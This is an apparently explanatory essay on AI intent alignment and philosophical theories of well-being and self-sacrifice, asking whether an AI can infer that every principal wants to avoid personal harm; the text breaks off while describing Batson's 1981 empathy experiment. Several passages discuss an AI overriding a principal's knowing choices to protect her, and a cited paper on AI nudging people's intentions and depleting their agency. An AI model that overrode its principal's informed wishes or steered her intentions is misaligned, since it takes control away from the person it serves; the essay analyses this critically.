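# People who lack a standing wish to avoid personal harm, and what an AI serving them should infer

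## What does it mean to say that everyone wants not to end up worse off?

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. In the simplest case, one system acts on behalf of one person, called its *principal*. The term comes from law and economics, where a client is the principal of her lawyer. An AI is *intent-aligned* if it is trying to do what its principal wants.

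People sometimes want things that are bad for them, so an AI with this property could leave a person worse off by giving her exactly what she asked for. A common answer is that such an AI would not really be doing what she wanted, because everyone fundamentally wants not to be harmed. People who give their lives for others, or who refuse medical treatment on religious grounds, look like counterexamples. Whether they are depends on which of two different things people might mean by that claim.

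### Trying to do what someone wants

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed the most widely used definition of alignment in 2018. He wrote that an AI, A, is aligned with its human operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares the AI to a human assistant who sincerely does her best for an employer. In his view, she is still aligned if she misunderstands an instruction, fails to foresee a side effect, or foresees it but doesn't realize that her employer would mind. More knowledge would make her a better assistant but no more aligned, because alignment describes her motives.

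"What H wants" can be read in two ways. Suppose A buys apples because it believes H likes them, when in fact H prefers oranges. On the *de re* reading (of the thing itself), A is not trying to do what H wants, because H does not want A to buy apples. On the *de dicto* reading (of the description), A is trying to do whatever H wants but is mistaken about what that is. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so the apple buyer is aligned. An AI can therefore harm its principal through an honest error about her wishes and still be aligned in his sense. This reading also applies to finding out what H wants, so an aligned AI decides whether to ask about apples and oranges by considering how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be.

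Christiano conceded that "what H wants" is even more problematic than "trying", and other researchers have specified it in different ways. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, a forum post about catastrophic risk from highly capable AI, lists several of their definitions. Jan Leike and colleagues refer to the user's intentions, Amanda Askell and colleagues refer to the overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes, and Iason Gabriel distinguishes what a person instructs from what she intends. In *Law-Following AI 1*, Cullen O'Keefe observed that such definitions generally only relate the AI's actions to some property of the human principal. They leave open which property.

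A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, uses a request for coffee to show the different ways an AI might serve someone. It might follow the literal command, fetch the coffee the way the person likes it, suggest tea because coffee would be unhealthy for her, or act in her best interests regardless of her commands. An AI of the last kind is designed to protect her, but it is no longer guided by what she wants. People who give the common answer hope to keep her wishes as the guide. They think an AI that understood those wishes well enough would end up protecting her anyway.

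### From intent to outcome

In *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, Hubinger (2020) offered an argument that seems to give them what they hope for. He first defined an agent as *impact aligned* if it "doesn't take actions that we would judge to be bad/problematic/dangerous/catastrophic". He then defined two further properties that together are supposed to guarantee impact alignment.

The first property is intent alignment, which Hubinger defined in his own way. His definition uses the agent's *behavioral objective*, the goal that an observer would infer from its behavior using perfect inverse reinforcement learning. An agent is intent aligned if the optimal policy for that objective is impact aligned, meaning that an agent that pursued the same goal and never made a mistake would do nothing that we would judge to be bad. The other property is *capability robustness*, which means that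 the agent performs well on its behavioral objective even in circumstances unlike those of its training. Hubinger claimed that the two properties together imply impact alignment.

In Hubinger's terms, intent alignment and robustness together ensure, nearly by definition, that an agent avoids bad actions. His definition of intent alignment already stipulates that perfectly pursuing the agent's goal leads to no bad actions, so he only needs to show that a robust agent comes close enough to doing that. Christiano's definition contains no such stipulation. A competent AI that is trying to do what its principal wants will mostly do what she wants, and whether that is good for her depends on what she wants. Because the two definitions differ, Hubinger's implication doesn't support the claim that intent alignment in Christiano's sense keeps people from harm.

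The discussion beneath *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* shows how the result came to be so close to the premise. Under an earlier definition, an agent was intent aligned if its behavioral objective was "aligned with humans". A reader asked what it means for an objective, rather than an agent, to be aligned. In reply, Hubinger borrowed his definition of outer alignment, which concerns whether the training goal is good. Someone then noticed that he had defined each notion in terms of the other, and he settled on the wording about optimal policies. A later reviewer still doubted the implication. The reviewer imagined an AI researcher with good aims who unknowingly builds a dangerous system, and could not say in what sense this researcher lacks capability robustness.

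Hubinger's test of impact is whether *we* would judge an action to be bad, and he wrote about alignment with humans in general. A principal who knowingly accepts harm may judge the AI's help to be good while most other people judge it to be terrible. Whether the help is bad by his test then depends on whose judgment counts, which his definition also does not settle.

### The objection and the reply

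Suppose a consultant asks her AI to plan her week so that a report is finished by Friday. The AI plans four hours of sleep a night. She finishes the report on Friday and falls ill on Saturday. The dispute about such a case goes in steps:

1. The AI was trying to do what its principal wanted, and it succeeded.
2. The principal ended up worse off.
3. So an AI can be intent aligned and competent and still harm the person it serves. This is the objection.
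4. But the principal wanted more than the report. She also wanted to stay healthy, although she did not mention it.
5. An AI that was trying to do what she wanted would have acted on that wish and protected her.
6. So the AI was not intent aligned after all, and step 1 is false. This is the reply.

Under Christiano's definition, step 6 needs a small correction. If the AI didn't know that the consultant minded losing sleep, it had the right motives but misunderstood what the consultant wanted. The conclusion should therefore be that the AI was either not intent aligned or not competent. The reply still works, because the objection was about an AI that is both intent aligned and competent.

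It also largely fits common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) discusses a woman, Nora, who wants to drink a cup of tea now. If someone brings her tea laced with arsenic, she might protest that she didn't get what she wanted, even though she has a cup of tea. Requests have unstated conditions, which usually include staying alive.

One reader of *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* gave this reply in a comment, arguing that a sufficiently strong form of intent alignment brings good social behavior with it, because every human intent includes an implied condition that the social order not be disrupted. For example, the reader said, an intent to clone a strawberry also implies that the person stays healthy and that traffic keeps moving while the AI works. Another reader objected that many people do intend to disrupt the social order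 or to do things that are bad for others, and the first did not disagree.

Nobody in that exchange challenged the rider about health, but the example was an easy case for it. Someone who wants a cloned strawberry has nothing to gain from getting sick, so the wish for health doesn't conflict with the wish for the strawberry. Applying the rider to every intent assumes that it would still hold when the two wishes do conflict, and the strawberry example is no evidence that it would.

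A second use of the reply concerns agency, meaning people's power to control their own future. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argued that AI systems aligned only to human intentions will gradually remove that power, because the systems also influence the intentions. In one of their simulations a human-like agent chose among four actions that were equally rewarding in the long run, while an AI with a perfect model of the agent's values nudged the value of the action it suggested. The nudges were 1/200 the size of the random fluctuations, and still a single action came to crowd out the rest. (They described the simulations as relatively trivial, and a toy model of this kind can show that such a drift is possible but not how likely it is among people.)

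A commenter answered that preferring agency is "a paradigmatic human value", so an AI that learned human values would learn this one too and would leave people their options. A defender of the paper broadly agreed but said this was not enough, because such an AI will still trade agency against the other things people value, a little at a time, unless something gives agency priority.

Mitelut and colleagues wanted to build that priority in. In their formal model, each goal open to a person contributes something to her agency. If an action shrinks one of these contributions, the model applies a penalty, which can be as severe as minus infinity. A large enough gain elsewhere can offset a loss of agency if the penalty is finite, but no gain can if it is infinite. Similarly, people who say that everyone wants not to end up worse off may mean either that a large enough gain can outweigh this wish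 or that nothing can.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

The *weak claim* is that everyone has some standing wish not to end up worse off, though other aims can outweigh it. The *strong claim* is that this wish outweighs all others, so no informed person would, on reflection, choose to end up worse off. Here "worse off" means having less well-being, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Theories differ over what well-being consists in.

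Let *w*(*x*) be the well-being that a person gets from an option *x*, and let *v*(*x*) be the degree to which *x* serves everything else she cares about for its own sake, such as other people, her duties or the truth. (Using a single number for all of these is a simplification.) On the weak claim, well-being breaks ties, so an informed person prefers A to B whenever *v*(A) = *v*(B) and *w*(A) > *w*(B). On the strong claim, well-being overrides everything else, so she prefers A whenever *w*(A) > *w*(B), regardless of *v*.

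The weak claim can be tested on actual people, because it predicts that a person will accept a reduction in harm if she gives up nothing she values. If the consultant can have the same report ready on the same Friday with seven hours of sleep instead of four, she will choose seven. If she sees that the two plans are otherwise equal and still insists on four, that is evidence against the weak claim.

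This test works only if the reduction takes away nothing that the person herself values. An outsider may overlook something she would lose, and sometimes the hardship is itself part of what she values. But if a defender of the weak claim explains every refusal by supposing that the offer threatened some hidden value, no refusal could count against the prediction. A refusal counts as explained only if there is separate evidence for the value, such as what the person says or other choices she makes.

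Passing the test does not favor the strong claim over the weak one, because both predict that a person will accept a reduction in harm when it requires giving up nothing. The claims can be told apart only in cases where reducing the harm means giving up something else. If the consultant could sleep properly only by handing in the report on Monday, and she knows what the lost sleep will do to her but chooses Friday anyway, she appears to have put the report above her well-being. The weak claim allows for that, but a defender of the strong claim has to say that she was misinformed, had not reflected, or was not worse off on the whole.

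### Standing wishes and higher-order wishes

Both claims attribute to people a wish they seldom think about. Philosophers call such a desire *standing*, as opposed to *occurrent*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ben, who wants a new pair of skates for two or three months before he gets them. For most of that time the desire plays no part in his thoughts or actions. Some philosophers regard a standing desire as a disposition to form desires when something prompts them, and not as a desire itself. The weak claim is compatible with either view, because a disposition to want safety whenever danger comes to mind would lead to the same prediction as a standing desire for it.

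A person can still have a wish when she acts against it. Someone who gets up to make breakfast may go on longing for her bed, but she stays up because she wants other things more. Philosophers commonly measure the strength of desires by how a person is disposed to act when she believes she cannot satisfy them both. The stronger desire is the one she is disposed to act on, all else being equal. So knowing that someone has a wish not to be harmed is not enough to know how strong it is relative to her other desires.

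Perhaps the wish not to be harmed has some other kind of authority, as the wish a person would want to be guided by. Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1971 paper that persons differ from other creatures in having desires about their own desires, or *higher-order* wishes. His best-known example is an addict who takes a drug unwillingly. The addict wants the drug, but he also wants that desire not to move him. He can regard the craving as "a force other than his own", as Frankfurt puts it in a passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College. Frankfurt contrasts him with a *wanton*, who may have the same conflicting desires but has no preference about which one moves him.

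The reply to the objection looks right for the unwilling addict. An AI that fetched him the drug would satisfy a desire he disowns, so in a plain sense it would not be doing what he wants. But this is because he rejects the craving. A willing addict would be harmed just as much, and he could not complain that the AI wasn't doing what he wants.

Higher-order wishes don't always favor the person's own well-being either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants to yell at a drunken reveler outside the window and wants not to act on that desire. He may fear having rocks thrown at the window, or he may want to be civil and tolerant for its own sake. A higher-order wish can serve self-protection or an ideal, and one that serves an ideal can work against self-protection. The consultant might be ashamed of how readily she gives up on things when she is tired and want her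 wish for comfort to have less influence. If an AI tried to protect her from her own ambition, it would be backing the desire she is trying to overcome.

*Standing* therefore describes whether a wish is active at the moment, while *higher-order* describes what the wish is for. A wish to stay healthy can be standing and first-order, and have no special claim to govern. *The self-unalignment problem*, a forum essay, makes a related point about definitions. Alignment is a relation between two systems, so what it means to align an AI with a human depends partly on what the human is like. If her wishes conflict, "what H wants" has no clear reference until something settles the conflict.

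### Why the weak claim does not carry the reply

Step 5 of the reply was that an AI trying to do what the consultant wanted would have protected her. The weak claim supports the reply only up to step 4, that she had a wish to stay healthy. Step 5 also requires that this wish outweighed her wish to finish by Friday, or would have if she had understood the harm to her health. The weak claim does not establish this, because it allows that other aims can outweigh such a wish.

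Three versions of the case show the difference. In the first, the consultant could have met the deadline just as well on a plan with proper sleep. The weak claim is then sufficient, and an AI that ignored the better plan served her badly. In the second, the deadline did require the lost sleep, but she did not know how ill it would make her. The reply may be right here too, but only if she would have chosen differently had she known, which the AI would need to find out about her in particular. In the third, she knew the cost to her health and accepted it. An AI that moved the deadline to protect her health would be acting on a wish she has but against what she wants it to do, and Christiano's definition is about what she wants it to do.

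*Consequences of misaligned AI*, a theoretical paper from 2020, models a world of limited resources in which the AI's reward function covers only some of the attributes that contribute to the principal's utility. It identifies conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete goal of this kind eventually leaves the principal arbitrarily worse off, whatever the starting point. "Worse off" here means lower utility for the principal, which can depend on things other than her own well-being. The result is a serious reason for an AI not to drop a wish merely because nobody mentioned it, and health is the sort of thing people leave out of a request. But if a principal cares more about her work or another person than about her health, an AI that attended only to her health would also be optimizing an incomplete goal.

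The reply holds for everyone only if the strong claim, or something close to it, is true. A single person who knowingly and freely chooses the option that is worse for her, after due reflection, is enough to refute that claim. Its defenders can respond that a person who gets what she most wanted has not ended up worse off, however much she suffered for it. Whether they are right depends on what well-being is.

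## What counts as being worse off?

Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three groups, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to *hedonism*, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. According to *desire theories*, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. According to *objective-list theories*, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. All three views imply that the consultant who gave up sleep for her report and fell ill on Saturday lost something, but they differ on what she lost.

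Hedonists would say she is worse off because being ill feels bad and because she misses whatever she would have enjoyed that weekend. On their view, an unnoticed disease that never caused her pain or reduced her pleasure would not make her worse off.

Desire theorists hold that a person loses out when she wants something and it doesn't happen. Heathwood (2014) notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most or all of them also think the loss is worse the more she wanted it. The illness is bad for the consultant because she wants to be well, and the finished report is good for her because she wanted it finished. A desire is satisfied if what the person wants happens, even if she feels nothing when it does.

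Objective-list theorists disagree about what belongs on the list. In *Sacrifices of Self*, Carbonell (2014) names health, knowledge, friendship, love, recreation and access to beauty as familiar entries. Her examples of losses include pain, bodily harm, and having less sleep, free time, privacy or time with loved ones. If sleep and health are on the list, the consultant lost something by sleeping four hours a night, even if she felt fine and did not care.

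If hedonism is true, the strong claim means that no informed person would, on reflection, choose a future with a worse balance of pleasure over pain than another she could have had. This is a bold psychological claim, and one person who chose such a future for the sake of a cause would refute it. An objective list theory makes particular cases harder to judge, because someone who loses sleep over her work may gain knowledge or friends by it, and the gains have to be weighed against the loss. But the strong claim could still be false. Desire theories are a special case because they define a person's good by what she wants, and the strong claim is itself about what people want.

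### Overvold's argument

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, examined theories that identify a person's self-interest with what she would most want to do, all things considered, if she had complete information. Richard Brandt had proposed a theory of this kind in 1972. It takes in every desire that survives full information, including a desire for someone else's happiness. When a person's desires conflict, her informed preference determines which act is best for her. Overvold argued that such theories make self-sacrifice impossible:

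1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if the person does it voluntarily, knows what it will cost her, and could have done something else that would have been better for her.
2. What a person does voluntarily is what she most wants to do.
3. If she also knows all the relevant facts, it is what she most wants to do when informed.
4. According to the theory, what she most wants to do when informed is what is best for her.
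5. So nothing else would have been better for her, and her act is not a self-sacrifice.

Overvold defended step 2 against the objection that people sometimes act from duty and against their inclinations. He used "want" to cover any motive, so a person who does her duty wants to do it. This makes step 2 nearly true by definition, but he thought the broad use was legitimate because Brandt used the word the same way. The argument would not apply to a theory that counted only some motives as desires.

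His example is a father who wants more than anything that his four sons attend an expensive college, and who gives up his life so that they can. Nearly everyone would call this a sacrifice, but if Brandt's theory were right, the father would have done what was best for himself. Brandt later accepted the criticism. Amartya Sen had already accused desire theories of "definitional egoism" in 1977, and other critics compared them to psychological egoism, the view that people ultimately pursue only their own good.

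### A strong claim that is true by definition

Overvold took this result as a reason to reject the theory. People who say that everyone fundamentally wants not to be harmed might welcome the result. If a person's good is whatever she would most want when informed, then no informed person ever most wants what is worse for her, and the strong claim is true of everyone, including the father.

On Brandt's theory, the claim that a person prefers A to B whenever *w*(A) > *w*(B) is trivially true. The well-being *w*(*x*) that she gets from an option represents her informed ranking of the options, which already reflects her concern for her sons, her duties and the truth. The claim therefore means only that she prefers A whenever she prefers A.

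An AI could learn nothing from this theory about health, pain or survival. Suppose the consultant knows exactly what the lost sleep will do to her and still chooses Friday. Friday is then better for her, according to the theory, and an AI that wants to keep her from ending up worse off should help her stay awake. If she doesn't know, the requirement of full information gives the AI a reason to tell her. An AI that relied on the theory also could not describe the father's death as a loss to him on balance.

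The common answer can look stronger than it is if "worse off" changes meaning. Someone who says the AI should have protected the consultant from being worse off means that she got ill. If the same person then says that someone like the father wasn't really worse off, they are using "worse off" to mean getting less of what one most wants. A wish not to be worse off in this second sense gives an AI no reason to protect anyone from illness.

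### Heathwood's reply

Chris Heathwood thinks that Overvold refuted only one kind of desire theory, which Heathwood (2011) calls *Life Preferentism* in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*. It holds that one life is better for a person than another if she prefers it, or would prefer it when informed. Heathwood defends a different kind, *Desire Satisfactionism*, which holds that one life is better for her than another if it contains a greater balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, with stronger desires counting for more. On this theory, the desires that matter are those she has within each life, as she lives it, and what she thinks now about the two lives as wholes has no special weight.

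Invented numbers make the difference clear. The father can choose between a short life in which his sons go to college and a long one in which they don't. The years before his decision add 30 to either life. In the short life, his sons' education adds 10 and the frustrated desires of his last moments take away 5, for a total of +35. In the long life, their missed education takes away 20. In Heathwood's story, he feels guilty from time to time but gets over it and lives well for decades, which adds 50, for a total of +60.

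The father knows all this and chooses the short life. Life Preferentism implies that the short life is better for him, because he prefers it. Desire Satisfactionism implies that it is worse for him by 25 points, which he gives up for his sons. He can prefer the worse life because his choice depends on what he wants now, whereas the totals also include everything he would have wanted later. Desire Satisfactionism gets this result even though it counts his desire for his sons' education in both lives.

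Heathwood argues that a person can know about a future desire without being moved by it. She may know that she will be glad to have gone to the dentist and still not want to go. He uses this point to answer the objection that nobody who vividly understood the two totals could prefer the life that satisfies fewer of her desires.

The dentist example involves weakness of will, so he adds one that doesn't. An evil genius offers a good Samaritan two futures. In one, she lives in decadence and desires nothing else, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she no longer wants them to. She chooses the toil, even though the decadent future has by far the better balance of satisfied desires. She gets no hidden reward for this, because after choosing she will lose the wish for others' happiness that led to her choice.

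Heathwood also has reasons for his theory that are unrelated to sacrifice. If someone wants to go cycling and does not know that it will rain, Life Preferentism in its simplest form implies that cycling is best for her. Desire Satisfactionism does not, because she will badly want to be elsewhere once she is wet. People also change their minds about their lives as a whole, so if a person's attitude to her life determined how good it was, the same life could be good relative to one year and bad relative to another. Heathwood thinks this makes as little sense as asking how long a life was relative to a certain time.

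On his theory, then, the strong claim could be false, because nothing in the idea of well-being prevents an informed person from choosing the life that is worse for her. But the father and the Samaritan are invented examples, so they show only that such a choice is possible, and whether real people make it is a question about their psychology.

The value of the long life also depends on which version of desire theory we use. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, distinguishes a *proactive* view, on which a person benefits from acquiring new desires that are then satisfied, from a *reactive* view, on which she benefits only from the satisfaction of desires she already has. Suppose that 30 of the 50 points in the father's later decades come from interests he has not yet developed. If the reactive view excludes those points, his long life falls to +30, and choosing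 the short one is no longer a sacrifice. The proactive view, however, awkwardly implies that an AI could make its principal better off by giving her new, easily satisfied wants and then satisfying them. A desire theorist cannot avoid this implication simply by switching to the reactive view, because Dietz argues that every general way of stating that view has significant drawbacks.

### Alice's Friday night

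The father's loss lies mostly in a future he will not have. Heathwood also considers a sacrifice whose gains and losses all occur in one evening. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends, but she decides to help at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. She stays all evening, fully aware of what she is missing.

Alice's staying at the soup kitchen instead of going to the disco looks like a small sacrifice, but his theory seems not to count it as one. If she stays voluntarily, she must want to be there more than at the disco. The soup kitchen therefore seems to satisfy her desires better, which would mean she has given up nothing.

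Heathwood thinks the last step is a mistake because it judges the evening at the disco by the desires Alice has while she is at the soup kitchen. His theory uses the desires she would have had at the disco. There she would have wanted to hear the next song and keep dancing with her partner, and she might have stopped thinking about the soup kitchen. On his theory, then, the disco could easily have been better for her. To rule this out, the objector has to stipulate that Alice would have spent the evening at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen and would have formed few new desires there. Heathwood says it is then no longer obvious that she made a sacrifice. She can deserve praise for going to the soup kitchen even if she lost nothing by it.

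He says the same about a person who gives to charity when not giving would have made her feel so guilty that giving was better for her overall. This seems right if "sacrifice" means a net loss. It also means that an observer cannot tell from Alice's choice whether she ended up worse off, because that depends on what she would have wanted had she gone to the disco.

### Which desires count?

Overvold offered a different solution, which keeps the idea that a person's good depends on what she would most want when informed, but excludes some of her desires. A desire counts only if what she wants could not happen unless she existed at the time. Her desire to eat a good meal counts, because she has to be alive to eat it. The father's desire that his sons go to college doesn't count, because they can go whether or not he is alive. If he had acted only on the desires that count, he would have chosen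 the long life, so he sacrifices himself by giving it up.

This restriction separates a person's well-being from the other things she cares about, as the weak and strong claims seem to require. But many desires are hard to classify this way. Heathwood objects that people's children, causes and favorite teams matter to how their own lives go. If someone's dearest wish tonight is that her team wins, and it does, then surely something has gone well for her. Overvold allowed that such events can affect a person's welfare by making her happy or successful, since she has to exist to be happy. The two still disagree about a fan who never finds out that her team won.

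The restriction also lets in desires it should keep out. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, considers the desire that I help you learn to ride a bike. I cannot help you unless I exist, so the desire passes Overvold's test. Yet if I make a great sacrifice to buy you the bike, it seems wrong to say that I gain as much as I would from satisfying any equally strong desire about my own life. A parent's desire to be the one who saves her child would pass the test in the same way, and her act would again not count as a sacrifice.

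The *scope problem* is the problem of deciding which desires bear on a person's well-being. It also includes whether she has to be aware that she has got what she wanted. In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* (2023), Forrester treats whether to adopt this epistemic requirement as one of the most important choices for a desire theory. The father does not live to see his sons at college, so with such a requirement his short life would lose the 10 points for their education and fall to +25, and his sacrifice would be larger.

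In a later paper, Heathwood proposed counting only the desires that come with real enthusiasm or attraction. Someone who drags herself to the soup kitchen from a sense of duty would then gain nothing from being there. Mariqueo-Russell objects that people can sacrifice themselves enthusiastically. A parent who sees what will otherwise happen to her children may be eager to take their place, and her eagerness does not make doing so any less of a sacrifice.

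Under any of these rules, an AI would have to make difficult judgments to sort a principal's wishes into those for her own good and those for other things. Without that sorting, the weak claim can only be stated roughly, because it is about what a person chooses when everything she cares about *other than* her well-being is equal. Some cases are still clear, such as a migraine that serves no purpose, which is bad for the person who has it on any of these theories, provided she wants it to stop.

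### Life, limbs and loves

Heathwood and Overvold both assume that self-sacrifice leaves a person worse off overall. Connie Rosati does not require a net loss, and puts more weight on what the person gives up. In a passage that Carbonell quotes, she writes that self-sacrifice involves giving up one's interests in a way that is "at the same time a sacrifice of self". Her standard examples are "life, limbs, and loves", meaning staying alive, keeping one's body whole, and the projects and relationships that matter most to a person.

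Suppose a woman loses a leg while rescuing her brother, but she is still better off than she would have been without him. She has sacrificed herself in Rosati's sense, but she is not a counterexample to the strong claim, because she did not choose the option that left her worse off. Her case does bear on the weak claim, because she would presumably have kept the leg if she could have rescued him without losing it.

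Carbonell also separates losses from net losses. A person who accepts a demotion to care for a sick relative has made a sacrifice even if the caring turns out to be worth more to her than the job, because the gain does not make up for the particular thing she lost. An AI's principal can likewise be glad of a choice on the whole and still have lost something she wanted to keep.

She has argued that people need a public standard, independent of what each of them values, to judge fairly when a loss is a sacrifice. She adopts Stephen Darwall's definition of a person's welfare as what one should want for her insofar as one cares about her, and uses an objective list to specify what that includes. An AI could use such a standard to decide what to watch for, such as lost sleep, injury and isolation. But because the standard does not depend on what the person wants, the AI cannot infer from it that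 she wants to avoid those things.

*Sacrifices of Self* is mainly about losses that Carbonell thinks no list can capture. William Queen, a US federal agent, went undercover in a California motorcycle gang in the late 1990s. He was ready for the violence and danger but had not foreseen how much the work would change him. His long beard and criminal appearance kept him from living as himself even off duty, and he lost his sense of who he was. In a study of 48 police officers on a three-week undercover course, observers saw 66 percent of them acting in their false identities outside the training.

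Carbonell argues that Queen lost more than well-being. A change in someone's well-being can be measured only if the person stays more or less the same, and Queen had changed so much that it was unclear whether to judge by the man who took the assignment or the man who came back from it. She concedes that this distinction may be too fine. Višak (2015), in *Sacrifices of self are prudential harms*, replied that such losses do harm the person's own good. The reply fits ordinary judgment, since anyone who cared about Queen would have wished him to keep his sense of himself. If Carbonell is right, however, a wish not to end up worse off would not cover everything a person can lose. Queen's case is not evidence against the strong claim, because he did not know what he was giving up and later regretted it.

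### Acting against a stronger desire

Each reply to Overvold so far drops an assumption that his argument needs. His own restriction drops the assumption that every desire counts, and Heathwood drops the assumption that satisfying present desires is always best for a person. Other philosophers deny that people always act from desires, and say a moral belief can move someone by itself. Mariqueo-Russell thinks this reply fails to explain many sacrifices. A man might give his life to save someone he loves even though he knows she will do great harm to others. His desire to save her seems to move him against his moral beliefs.

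Mariqueo-Russell himself gives up a fourth assumption, that desires move people in proportion to their strength. He describes someone who spends a sunny day doing the dull but important work of handing out leaflets about air pollution instead of going to the park. As he reads Heathwood, she is acting on her strongest desires at the time, so her loss has to lie in desires she will have later. Mariqueo-Russell thinks this misdescribes her experience, because she feels as if she is frustrating stronger desires than she is satisfying. He suggests that she is in fact doing so, because her weaker desire to help moves her more than its strength would predict. On this account, she is worse off that afternoon because she has a stronger desire to be in the park.

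This would support the weak claim. If Mariqueo-Russell is right, a person can still strongly want what she is giving up while she gives it up. The woman with the leaflets would surely hand them out in the park if just as many people would take them there. But he means his explanation to cover only some sacrifices. He accepts Heathwood's account of others, such as large donations made in youth whose cost the donor doesn't feel until middle age. So he has not shown that everyone who makes a sacrifice has a desire of this kind, let alone that everyone has a general wish not to end up worse off.

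The evidence is also mostly about how such acts feel, which other theories can explain. Neil Sinhababu suggests that people may keep at a task like this because they are averse to falling short morally, and that escaping an aversion does not bring the satisfaction that usually comes with getting what one wants. Mariqueo-Russell answers that we would then expect people to feel relief when they sacrifice something, and they seldom do. Philosophers who measure the strength of a desire by what a person is disposed to do would reject his description. They would take the woman's choice as a sign that her desire to hand out the leaflets is the stronger one.

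The strong claim was that the wish not to end up worse off outweighs all others, so no informed person would choose to end up worse off. If he is right that a desire's strength can differ from its power to move someone, the second half of that claim no longer follows from the first. A person's wish for her own good could be her strongest, and she could still knowingly act against it.

Telling an AI to serve the stronger desire, and so get the woman to the park, would not rescue the common answer, because the strength of her desires doesn't distinguish her from someone with a weak will. On Mariqueo-Russell's account, a person who stays up late when she meant to go to bed is also acting on a weaker desire that moves her too much. That person might welcome an AI that sided with her stronger desire, while the woman with the leaflets would have every reason to resent it. To tell them apart, an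 AI would have to know which of the two stands by what she is doing.

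## Do people who sacrifice themselves for others still want to avoid harm?

The father who dies so that his sons can go to college is an invented case, and a defender of the strong claim can say that real people are not like him. On this view, people who appear to sacrifice themselves are secretly serving themselves, because they want praise, a clear conscience, or relief from the sight of suffering. According to a story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Thomas Hobbes said something similar about himself after giving alms to a beggar, explaining that the gift relieved his own distress as well as the beggar's.

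### Three forms of egoism

*Psychological egoism* is the doctrine that people ultimately act only out of self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* distinguishes this doctrine from two weaker versions, which makes three forms in all:

- People help others only as a means to their own good.
- People may care about others for their own sake, but whenever they act, a desire for their own good is also among their motives.
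- People may care about others for their own sake, but they never voluntarily do what they expect will leave them worse off.

The last of these, which we can call the *no-sacrifice thesis*, is close to the strong claim. The strong claim is slightly narrower because it covers only people who are informed and have reflected, so it would be true if the no-sacrifice thesis were true. A smoker who lights a cigarette she knows is bad for her, and wishes she wouldn't, is a counterexample to the no-sacrifice thesis but not to the strong claim.

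The weak claim doesn't depend on any form of egoism. A woman can give a kidney purely for a stranger's sake even though her wish for her own good gives her a reason to keep it.

Altruism also doesn't have to involve sacrifice. The encyclopedia's example is a man who is too ill to use his theater ticket and calls the box office so that someone else can have it. He may be acting entirely for the other person, but he loses nothing. So showing that people sometimes care about others for those others' sake isn't enough to refute the strong claim. People must also sometimes put others first when they expect to end up worse off.

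### Hunger and other desires

Some egoists think they can prove their view without observing anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument of this kind, based on ideas in Plato's dialogues:

1. What moves people to act is always a desire.
2. All desires work like hunger. A hungry person doesn't want food for its own sake, but for the satisfaction she will feel once she has eaten.
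3. So when someone gives a friend a present, what she really wants is the satisfaction she will feel when the friend is pleased.

The usual reply is that many desires, unlike hunger, aim at something other than one's own satisfaction. Suppose a mother wants her young children to prosper long after she is dead. She won't be there to enjoy it, and she can't be confident that anything she does now will help, so the desire brings her little satisfaction while she is alive. If she sets aside money for them that she needs herself, she is making the kind of sacrifice that, according to the no-sacrifice thesis, nobody makes.

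Step 1 also has a problem. If "desire" covers every motive, as "want" did for Overvold, the step is true but leaves open what people desire. In the ordinary sense of "desire", the step is false, because people often say "I don't want to do this, but I think I ought to" and then do it.

The encyclopedia's own view is that people differ. Some are never altruistic, some are altruistic only when they lose nothing by it, and many will accept a loss for others, small or very large. It recommends judging each person by what we can find out about her motives. It acknowledges that the second form of egoism is hard to refute, because people don't know all their own motives and might always have a self-interested one they haven't noticed.

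### Butler's argument

Joseph Butler, an English bishop, published the most famous argument against egoism in his sermons of 1726. In *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, Moran (2025) explains it by distinguishing the *subject* of a desire, the person who has it, from its *object*, what she wants. The fact that all of a person's desires are her own doesn't mean they are all about her.

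A desire can be satisfied without the person being pleased, as when someone finally becomes famous and finds that fame is empty. If a man wants to help a stranger across the street, his desire is satisfied when the stranger reaches the other side. An egoist who points out that the man got what he wanted has therefore not shown that he was after a pleasant feeling.

Butler also argued that self-love could not be anyone's only motive. A person's happiness consists at least partly in getting things she wants, so she has to want particular things before self-love has anything to promote. Moran compares this to a point John Rawls made about benevolence. If I want to help someone and ask what she cares about, and she says only that she wants her life to go as well as possible, I still don't know what to do. According to Moran, the egoist must say either that people aim at whatever they aim at,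 which excludes nothing, or that they aim at happiness without wanting any of the things that would make them happy, which is incoherent.

I think Butler's argument refutes the view that people want nothing but their own good. It is weaker against the strong claim that people want all sorts of things, but the wish not to end up worse off always outweighs the rest. Someone could want her friends to flourish for their own sake and still help them only when doing so didn't leave her worse off. Butler also wrote that without particular desires, self-love would have nothing to pursue "excepting only that of avoiding pain". His argument therefore doesn't rule out that people want above all not to be hurt, so we have to look at what they do.

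### Taking someone else's shocks

If people help to stop feeling distressed, as Hobbes said he did when he gave his gift, they should help less when they can walk away. Daniel Batson, a social psychologist, and his colleagues tested this in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). In the first experiment, 44 female students each watched another young woman apparently receive a series of electric shocks and react badly to them. The students could then offer to take the remaining shocks themselves.

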